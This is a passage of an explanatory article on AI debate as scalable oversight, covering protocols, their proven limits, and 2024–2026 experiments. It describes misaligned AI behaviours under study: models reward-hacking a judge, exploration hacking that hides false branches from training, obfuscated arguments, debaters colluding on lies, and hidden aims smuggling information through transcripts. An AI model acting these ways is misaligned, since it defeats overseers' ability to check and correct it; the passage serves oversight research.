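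With a limit of 4, Alice loses as soon as she splits a claim into ten parts that must all hold. She could keep ρ at 2 by splitting each claim into two parts, but the tree would then need more levels. A tree with 20 levels of two-part splits has more than a million leaves, and Bob would need more than a million debates, on average, for each catch. The obfuscated argument about RSA-2048 works this way, so Bob has no useful chance against it by sampling.

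Denying a conjunction is much easier. If Alice says a claim is false because one particular subclaim out of ten is false, her conclusion depends only on that subclaim. It gets a weight of 1, the other nine get 0, and Bob always picks it.

Li and colleagues defend the limit by arguing that people should distrust any argument that depends on many uncertain judgements and fails if one of them is wrong. That is reasonable advice for a review of published studies. But Barnes's objection to prover-estimator debate applies here too, because an honest debater whose only argument is a long chain of steps still loses.

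### The matching lower bound

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol of this kind can do much better. They combine Bob and the judge into one checker, who sees Alice's whole tree and can talk to her as much as they like, but can learn how a person would judge a leaf only by asking. The checker can choose each question after hearing the answer to the last. If every split in the tree has a sensitivity of at least ρ, the checker needs at least 0.9 × ρ<sup>d</sup> questions to be wrong no more than 5% of the time. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, this is 58.

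For example, if a conjunction has 1,000 leaves, all judged true, a checker who asks ten questions looks at each leaf 1% of the time on average, so at least one leaf is checked no more than 1% of the time. If people judged that leaf false and everything else stayed the same, the right answer would change from yes to no. But at least 99% of the time, the checker would see no difference and so would give the same verdict.

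For other rules, the proof changes a whole sensitive block of leaves instead of one. Alice's best way of hiding errors spreads them so thinly that some block gets very little of the checker's attention. Finally, the proof shows that sensitivities multiply from level to level, so a tree of depth d has a total sensitivity of at least ρ<sup>d</sup>. Gilmer, Saks and Srinivasan had already studied how such measures combine, in *Composition limits and separating examples for some Boolean function complexity measures* (2013), and their theory gives the same growth rate.

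The bound holds only if all the leaves ask different questions, since a conjunction of 1,000 copies of one question needs only one answer. It also applies only to a particular tree, and a different argument for the same conclusion might be less sensitive. Because the bound counts Bob's questions together with the judge's, it limits the total work of checking more than the time people spend on it. If Bob can predict people's judgements well, he can run most of the debates privately and take only a promising one to a person.

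The most important condition is that human judgement is a black box. A checker who could read the rules behind a person's judgements might be able to use the algebraic methods that let a single prover settle any problem in PSPACE. Li and colleagues think this is implausible for people, but suggest that some weaker assumption about human judgement might be enough. They also wonder whether Bob could use his own abilities, since their protocol doesn't use the fact that he can solve the same problems as Alice. Their lower bound lets Alice be arbitrarily powerful, so a protocol that used her limits might do better.

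### One prover and no opponent

If Bob only does calculations and draws random numbers, debate may not need an opponent. In July 2026, three months before the sensitivity protocol, Chen, Kalai and Xi showed in *How to Avoid Debate* how to check some computations with a single untrusted prover. They objected that debate needs two models of equal ability, at least one of them truthful.

This can't work for every computation that relies on human judgement. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved in 2025 that if the result hinges on every answer from the black box, the checker has to verify them all. Chen and colleagues therefore mostly consider robust computations. A computation is ε-robust if its result stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the answers are wrong. One version works like this:

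1. The prover carries out the whole computation and records every question to the black box and every answer.
2. She sends the checker a short code calculated from the record. She can later reveal any entry and prove that it matches the code, but can't alter an entry without breaking the cryptography.
3. She gives a cryptographic proof that she knows a record that matches the code and leads to the result she claims.
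4. The checker picks 2/ε entries at random, and she reveals them.
5. The checker puts those questions to the black box and accepts the result if all the answers match.

If the result is false, more than a fraction ε of the recorded answers must be wrong. With ε = 5%, the checker looks at 40 entries, and the chance of missing every error is less than 0.95<sup>40</sup>, or about 13%. Three independent runs reduce this to about 0.2%. The prover can't adapt her answers to the checker's choices because she has already sent the code.

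The paper gives four versions, and the table leaves out smaller factors from the costs.

| Form of the computation | Condition | Questions to the black box | Which dishonest provers it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions known at the start | ε-robust | 1/ε | All |
| Questions in k stages, each depending on earlier answers | ε-robust | k/ε | All |
| Any order of questions | ε-robust | 1/ε | Those that can't break the cryptography |
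| Any order of questions | Black box is a low-degree polynomial | 1 | Those that can't break the cryptography |

The single-question version doesn't require a robust computation, but its black box must have a special mathematical form. The prover describes all her questions with one polynomial and all the answers with another, and the checker compares them at one random point, which usually doesn't correspond to any real question. A standard method extends a database so that it can return a value at such a point, but a person has no way to give one.

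Li and colleagues point out that robustness is a special case of low sensitivity in which every answer has the same weight. In the three-level tree of majority votes, with 66 of 99 subclaims true at each level, at least 17<sup>3</sup>, or 4,913, of the 970,299 leaves (about 0.5%) must be wrong to change the result. A checker who samples leaves evenly needs about 590 of them for a 95% chance of finding an error, compared with about 190 debates under the sensitivity protocol. The single prover must also write out all 970,299 answers first, while Alice states at most 56,430 subanswers in 190 debates. However, Alice must be able to answer claims near the top of the tree without working through everything below them.

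Chen and colleagues think robustness is a natural requirement because people make mistakes, and a result that depends on every one of their answers is of little use. They suggest that developers could make a task robust by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. This protects against individual slips, but it doesn't help with a conjunction. Suppose a plan depends on 1,000 judgements that must all be yes, and 101 people make each one. Changing the majority on a single judgement takes 51 wrong answers out of 101,000, so ε is only about 0.05%. The checker would have to look at about 4,000 entries, more than the 1,000 judgements in the original plan.

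### Resetting the prover

Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, replaced the cryptography with a simpler tool. Developers control the machine that runs the prover, so they can save and restore the prover's state. The checker saves this state after the prover completes its record, then restores it before asking for each entry. The prover therefore has no memory of the other questions and can't adjust its answers to fit them. Barnes and colleagues had used the same idea for cross-examination in 2020.

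The protocol still uses about 1/ε questions to the black box and works even against a prover with unlimited computing power. It fails if the prover can store notes somewhere that the checker doesn't reset.

Guan and colleagues also built and tested the protocol. Their black box, taken from the 2018 experiment with handwritten digits, was a small network that guesses a digit from six visible pixels. Each computation ran the network on many random selections of pixels from one image and reported whether most of its guesses matched a proposed digit. The checker needed a median of 76 queries to the network for the smallest computation, which used 256 selections, and 80 for the largest, which used about 67 million. The median hardly changed because the majority's margin, and therefore the computation's robustness, stayed about the same. The chance of accepting a false result was less than one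 in a trillion.

Checking took less computing time than running the whole computation only above about seven million selections. At the largest size, the checker took about an eighth as long as the computation, and the prover took about 60 times as long. The test only looked up stored answers, so these ratios would improve if a person or a large model answered each question.

The experiment shows that the protocol runs, but it gives little evidence about realistic tasks. Guan and colleagues chose 50 images on which the vote was robust, and they acknowledge that a checker could have estimated the majority from about as many random selections without a prover. A prover becomes useful when later questions depend on earlier answers, which they did not in this test.

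Both single-prover methods also need a complete description of the computation before checking starts. They would suit the caffeine review, where a researcher has already written the plan, but not a question where nobody knows what steps to take. Chen and colleagues leave that case open. In the sensitivity protocol, Alice proposes each split as the debate reaches it, and people only have to recognise that the split is valid.

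## 2024 to 2026: Experiments with trained language models

Unless the rules make up for a poor choice, the exponential saving needs a challenger who picks the right branch. Proofs describe what such a challenger would achieve, but only experiments can show whether training produces one. Most debates between language models don't test this, because they are free-form. Two models argue in ordinary prose, and the judge reads what they write. Alice doesn't have to state a full set of subanswers, Bob doesn't have to dispute exactly one of them, and the judge has no huge question tree to avoid. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026) studies this format.

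A direct test would use a question tree too large for the judge to check in full and measure p, the probability from the earlier calculation that Bob picks a false subanswer at each level. Free-form debates test the more basic question of whether an opponent helps the judge at all.

### Debate against a single adviser

Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer and the judge can question it. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), experiments by Michael, Khan, Kenton and their colleagues in 2023 and 2024 found that judges were less accurate with a consultant assigned to defend the wrong answer half the time than with two debaters. Many human judges made mistakes because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. Much of the early work used a reading test in which only the debaters could see the passage. In *On Scalable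 Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, Kenton and colleagues extended the comparison to mathematics, coding, logic and multimodal reasoning, using weaker language models in place of human judges.

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, went further and trained the debaters. On a reading task, judges answered more accurately after debates between models trained to win. Training a consultant to persuade the judges did not improve their accuracy.

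*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports a similar contrast in mathematics. The experiment trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. When the model worked alone, it soon learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, and its real performance fell. When a critic argued against it, the judge stayed reliable throughout training, and at its best the model recovered 45% of the performance gap. The paper warns that without limits on the players, the critic may learn to exploit the judge instead.

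These results support one claim in the 2018 proposal, that training against an opponent is safer than training to please a judge, but they don't show that the opponent can find one error among a million leaves of the question tree.

### One objection does most of the work

In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied debates in which one model proposes a solution and a critic of the same strength decides whether to agree with it. The two then exchange rebuttals, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. The researchers found almost no gain from exchanges after the first objection, which gives little sign that depth matters. They didn't train any of the models.

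The table shows the judge's macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives equal weight to recognising correct and wrong solutions. In the "More from the proposer" column, the proposer explains the solution further and there is no critic.

| Task | Debaters / judge | Solution only | More from the proposer | One critique | Critique and rebuttals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
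| Logic | Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |

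Rebuttals never raise the score by more than 0.02 and sometimes lower it. A critique can name a test case on which a program fails, which gives the judge something definite to check. Unlike path selection, these rules don't require each rebuttal to move the dispute to a smaller claim, so the result provides little evidence about deep trees.

It does show how much the judge relies on Bob, the critic. For the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall, roughly the share of cases it gets right, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judges mostly just accepted the critic's verdict, despite instructions to check the solution themselves. One researcher objected in a comment on the post that a critic who is free to agree isn't an adversary, and that the method sounded more like a grader with extra help.

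Language models used as judges may also be a poor guide to how people would judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) compares judges' answers before and after a debate, so that a judge who already knew the answer doesn't count as a success for debate. People corrected their mistakes, but weaker models didn't. Judges who were less confident at the start gained more. This matters for the plan to save human time by training a model to predict people's verdicts, because the model's verdicts would have to change when a person's would.

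### Training Alice and Bob on a tree

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained models on debates that follow a tree. They based their experiment on prover-estimator debate, in which Bob gives probabilities for Alice's subclaims and Alice picks the next one to examine. The questions came from QuALITY, a multiple-choice reading test whose passages are often several thousand words long. Each debate began with the claim that a particular answer was correct, and Alice split this claim into subclaims until she reached one simple enough to check.

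Guan and Hou started Alice and Bob as identical copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small language model, then trained them separately. Larger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, replaced the human judge at the leaves. They checked each leaf several times, and the majority verdict counted.

The two debaters learned from different rewards:

- **Bob** learned to minimise his Brier score, the squared gap between his probability and the truth (1 for a true subclaim, 0 for a false one). If he says 0.8 and the subclaim is true, his score is 0.04. If it is false, his score is 0.64. Always saying 0.5 gives 0.25.
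- **Alice** earned rewards for exposing subclaims on which Bob's probabilities were wrong and for splits that led to the correct answer. She learned by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

Training ran for up to 100 rounds. Bob's model changed after every round and Alice's after every fifth, to match the Stackelberg equilibrium in the theory.

Neither Alice nor Bob learned much. Bob's Brier score did not reach some of the worst values seen in a comparison run without training, but it kept fluctuating without steadily improving. His accuracy stayed around 60%. Alice's average reward was mostly negative, and her behaviour hardly differed from the original model's. Guan and Hou write that a frozen Alice would probably have done about as well.

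Versions with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did no better. The largest took four days and used 200 gigabytes of graphics memory for 120 rounds. In a sample debate from the 3-billion version, Alice's first subclaim didn't properly represent the main claim, and the next had little to do with the first. Bob gave probabilities near 0.5 at every level, even though he had access to the passage.

### Failure to learn, or a bad equilibrium

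The results in *When Debate Fails* mostly have simpler explanations than the one in its abstract, which says that agents converge to degenerate strategies, either exploiting Bob's weaknesses or settling into an equilibrium that conveys no information. A model that hardly changes can't have learned to exploit anyone, and Bob's guesses near 0.5 could just mean that he didn't know the answers.

Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between incentives and optimisation. The theory assumes that Bob can give accurate probabilities, that Alice can find and exploit his errors, and that the judge's verdicts are reliable. There were problems with all three assumptions in their experiment, and each problem made the others worse. Incoherent subclaims are hard to judge, so the verdicts became noisy. Bob learned little from these verdicts, and Alice then got no clear signal about which of his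 probabilities to attack. They say their results don't refute the protocol, but they consider the failure structural and not just a consequence of small models.

Their evidence doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Alice's model was updated every fifth round, so it changed only about 20 times in 100 rounds, and the penalty kept it close to its starting point. The researchers list small models, shallow trees and poor supervision of the splits as likely causes. The debates never included an argument with a deliberately hidden flaw, so they don't test obfuscation.

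The rewards also differ from those in the theory, because the game wasn't zero-sum and Bob learned from labels that marked which subclaims were true. Checking a leaf several times makes the verdict more reliable, but it doesn't make Alice's argument stable in the sense the theory requires. The experiment also predates the corrected rules, which came out a month later, in July 2026.

The experiment therefore shows that a straightforward attempt with small models can fail before it reaches the difficult part of the theory. It's weak evidence about larger models that can already split a question sensibly. Guan and Hou propose to establish that ability first. They would make the leaf verdicts reliable, collect a set of coherent splits, and train Bob on those before the two learn together. Only then would they test arguments with hidden flaws.

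They describe a second version that is much closer to the 2018 rules, in which a challenger picks one subclaim to attack and the debate continues from there to a leaf. They give no results for this version, but comparing it with the main one would show whether Bob's probabilities improve path selection.

### Regret and the size of the game

Training might not reach an equilibrium even with capable models. Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that developers can train prover-estimator debaters with standard methods that converge to Stackelberg equilibria. This leaves open whether the methods used for language models converge in a game this large.

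Game theorists often study convergence through regret, which is the number of points a player missed by not using the best fixed strategy throughout. Suppose Alice scores 60 points in 100 debates, and the best fixed strategy would have scored 70 against the same opponents. Her regret is 10, or 0.1 per debate. In a zero-sum game, if both players' average regret shrinks towards zero, their average play approaches an equilibrium. However, the latest version of each debater may still be cycling through strategies, as Irving and colleagues feared.

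Standard methods keep track of every possible strategy, which is impossible when a strategy can be any sequence of sentences. *AI Safety by Debate via Regret Minimization* (Hazan, 2023) gives 2<sup>1000</sup> as a rough, perhaps low, estimate of the number of strategies. *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) therefore assumes that each debater can use an oracle that finds the best reply to everything the opponent has done so far.

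Choosing the best reply to past play isn't enough, because it is predictable. In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent can win every round against a player who always chooses the move that would have done best so far. Some randomness in the choice prevents this. With a suitably randomised oracle, average regret after T debates is about √(ln N / T), where N is the number of strategies, ignoring constant factors. For 2<sup>1000</sup> strategies, ln N is about 693, so about 70,000 debates bring average regret down to about 0.1. With exact best replies, an efficient method may still have regret on the order of √N, which is more than 10<sup>150</sup> in this example.

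The size of the game is therefore not an insurmountable obstacle in itself. But the theory assumes an oracle that gives Bob the best reply in one step, so it can't show whether he would learn to find that reply himself. Finding it is the hardest part of his job, and he can't do it against an obfuscated argument.

Chen, Chen and colleagues also tried adding randomness to real debates, without training the models. GPT-3.5 played both debaters and the judge on 100 of the easier QuALITY questions, with up to five rounds per debate. In one variant, the debaters saw the judge's current probabilities with random noise added. In another, they chose their words more randomly, and a third combined the two. All three variants raised the share of correct verdicts, but only the combined variant's increase was statistically significant (p = 0.045, one-tailed). This is weak evidence because three variants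 were compared against the same control. Hazan said at the time that the algorithm wasn't yet practical.

### When the debaters don't know the judge

The regret calculation also assumes that the same game repeats with fixed payoffs. In training, each debate may be about a new question, and the debaters have to learn from single verdicts what the judge will accept. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) argue that learning should be central to the theory, because an AI's advantage over people probably comes more from what it has learned about the world than from raw computing power.

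They show that a challenger who minimises losses in the worst case can be useless. In one example, Alice can use either of two arguments to debate a yes-or-no question with Bob. One is conclusive, so the judge gives the correct answer whatever Bob says, but with the other the judge adopts whichever answer Bob supports. Alice doesn't know which argument is conclusive or which answer is correct. She picks an answer and an argument at random, keeps them as long as she wins, and tries another combination when she loses.

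In Bob's worst case, Alice always gives the correct answer with the conclusive argument, so he loses every debate whatever he does. Judged by the worst case, all his strategies are equally good, including always agreeing with her. But if he always agrees, one time in four she starts with the wrong answer and the inconclusive argument, and nobody ever corrects her. If he always supports the opposite answer, she loses with every combination of answer and argument except the right one, and tries only 1.5 wrong combinations on average before finding it.

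Lechner and colleagues propose measuring Bob's regret, which counts only the debates that he lost but could have won. The number of wrong answers is then at most the sum of his regret and Alice's. Regret is a standard for choosing a training method. Developers can't use it directly as a reward because they don't know which debates Bob could have won. Ordinary training rewards average wins, so it might well teach Bob to disagree in this example. But the example shows why a proof about worst-case losses doesn't guarantee a useful challenger.

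In another constructed example, even debaters who minimise regret can be wrong about half the questions, while two debaters who cooperate make at most one mistake. Irving and colleagues had feared that debaters with a shared reward would agree on consistent lies. Lechner and colleagues avoid that problem by assuming both debaters want to learn the correct answers.

They also examine a judge who sometimes errs. In ordinary online learning, 100 wrong labels lead to roughly 100 extra mistakes plus a smaller term. In learning through debate, wrong verdicts can cause many more mistakes. On some problems where a learner makes at most ten mistakes with a perfect judge, 100 wrong verdicts can cause on the order of 1,000. The researchers chose these problems to show this effect, so its size in real training is unknown.

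### A Bob who never tries the right branch

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), the UK AI Security Institute, or UK AISI, set out what a developer would need to show before relying on debate training. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In this one, an AI agent does research inside an AI company. It works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours, sends back a report, and the company resets the data centre. The developer has to defend four claims:

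1. Training has brought the debaters close to the best equilibrium play.
2. Near such an equilibrium, the system gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. The error rate stays that low during use, because training continues.
4. Errors at that rate can't cause unacceptable harm in this setting.

Most of the protocols since 2018 bear on the second claim. UK AISI had little evidence for the first. A proof can show that suitable debaters exist, and a developer can see when further training stops raising debaters' scores. But a plateau shows only that training has settled, not that it has produced suitable debaters. The closest theoretical result covers games small enough to write out as a table, and debate is too large for that. The institute also noted that models may reach answers through rules of thumb that they can't easily turn into step-by-step arguments.

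The main risk it identified was exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying a strategy so that training won't reinforce it. Suppose Bob never disputes a maintenance estimate. His p could be zero for these estimates and 0.99 for every other kind of claim. Because he never wins a debate by disputing one, training never teaches him to do so, and Alice can safely lie about maintenance. Both scores still level off, as they would at an honest equilibrium.

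The developer therefore needs an exploration guarantee, meaning evidence that the models aren't passing up large rewards from strategies they haven't tried. UK AISI had several ideas but no reliable method. One idea was to draw many answers from a trusted model and see how much better the best one does. Another was to keep Alice fixed and train Bob further against her. If her score barely falls, that is evidence against exploration hacking. In the example, further training might push Bob to dispute a maintenance estimate, which would lower her score. If he kept avoiding those estimates, the test would miss the problem, which may be why the institute expected to need methods for inspecting the models' internals.

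UK AISI concluded that nobody could yet make a strong argument for safety on this basis. Without an exploration guarantee, good results in training don't show that Bob would find a false branch of a kind he has never challenged.

### Honest debaters with other aims

Even if training succeeds and both debaters are honest, they still choose what the judge reads. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives each debater two objectives, winning and a hidden aim that the judge knows nothing about. Many strategies may win equally often, so a debater can pick whichever best serves the hidden aim.

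They work this out for the 2023 protocol, in which Alice states the probability that a person would answer yes at each step. The judge has to allow small errors, so even in the most favourable case, where K is 1, Bob's objection succeeds only if Alice's figure differs from the judge's estimate by at least 1/600, or about 0.0017. Suppose the true probability is 0.750. Alice can say 0.751 if the answer to some unrelated question is yes, and 0.749 if it is no. These shifts change the probability of the final result by less than 0.001, so she wins about as often as she would without them.

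One such shift reveals almost no information, but Holland and colleagues show that the total can grow in proportion to the number of steps, so the transcript of a long debate can contain substantial information about a question that nobody asked. They measure only how much information is there, not whether the judge would notice or understand it. The result is purely theoretical, and they don't claim that trained models behave this way.

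As a partial remedy, Bob looks for discrepancies that persist over many rounds as well as for single errors. This leaves Alice less room to shift her figures but gives the judge more work. The remedy limits only this way of passing on information.

Path selection gives honest debaters a similar freedom to choose which error the judge hears about. Suppose Alice's comparison of two transit designs contains two false figures, one for construction costs and one for noise. Bob can win honestly by disputing either. If he wants the city to worry about noise, he follows the noise branch to the bottom, and the judge correctly rejects the comparison without hearing that the construction figure was also wrong.
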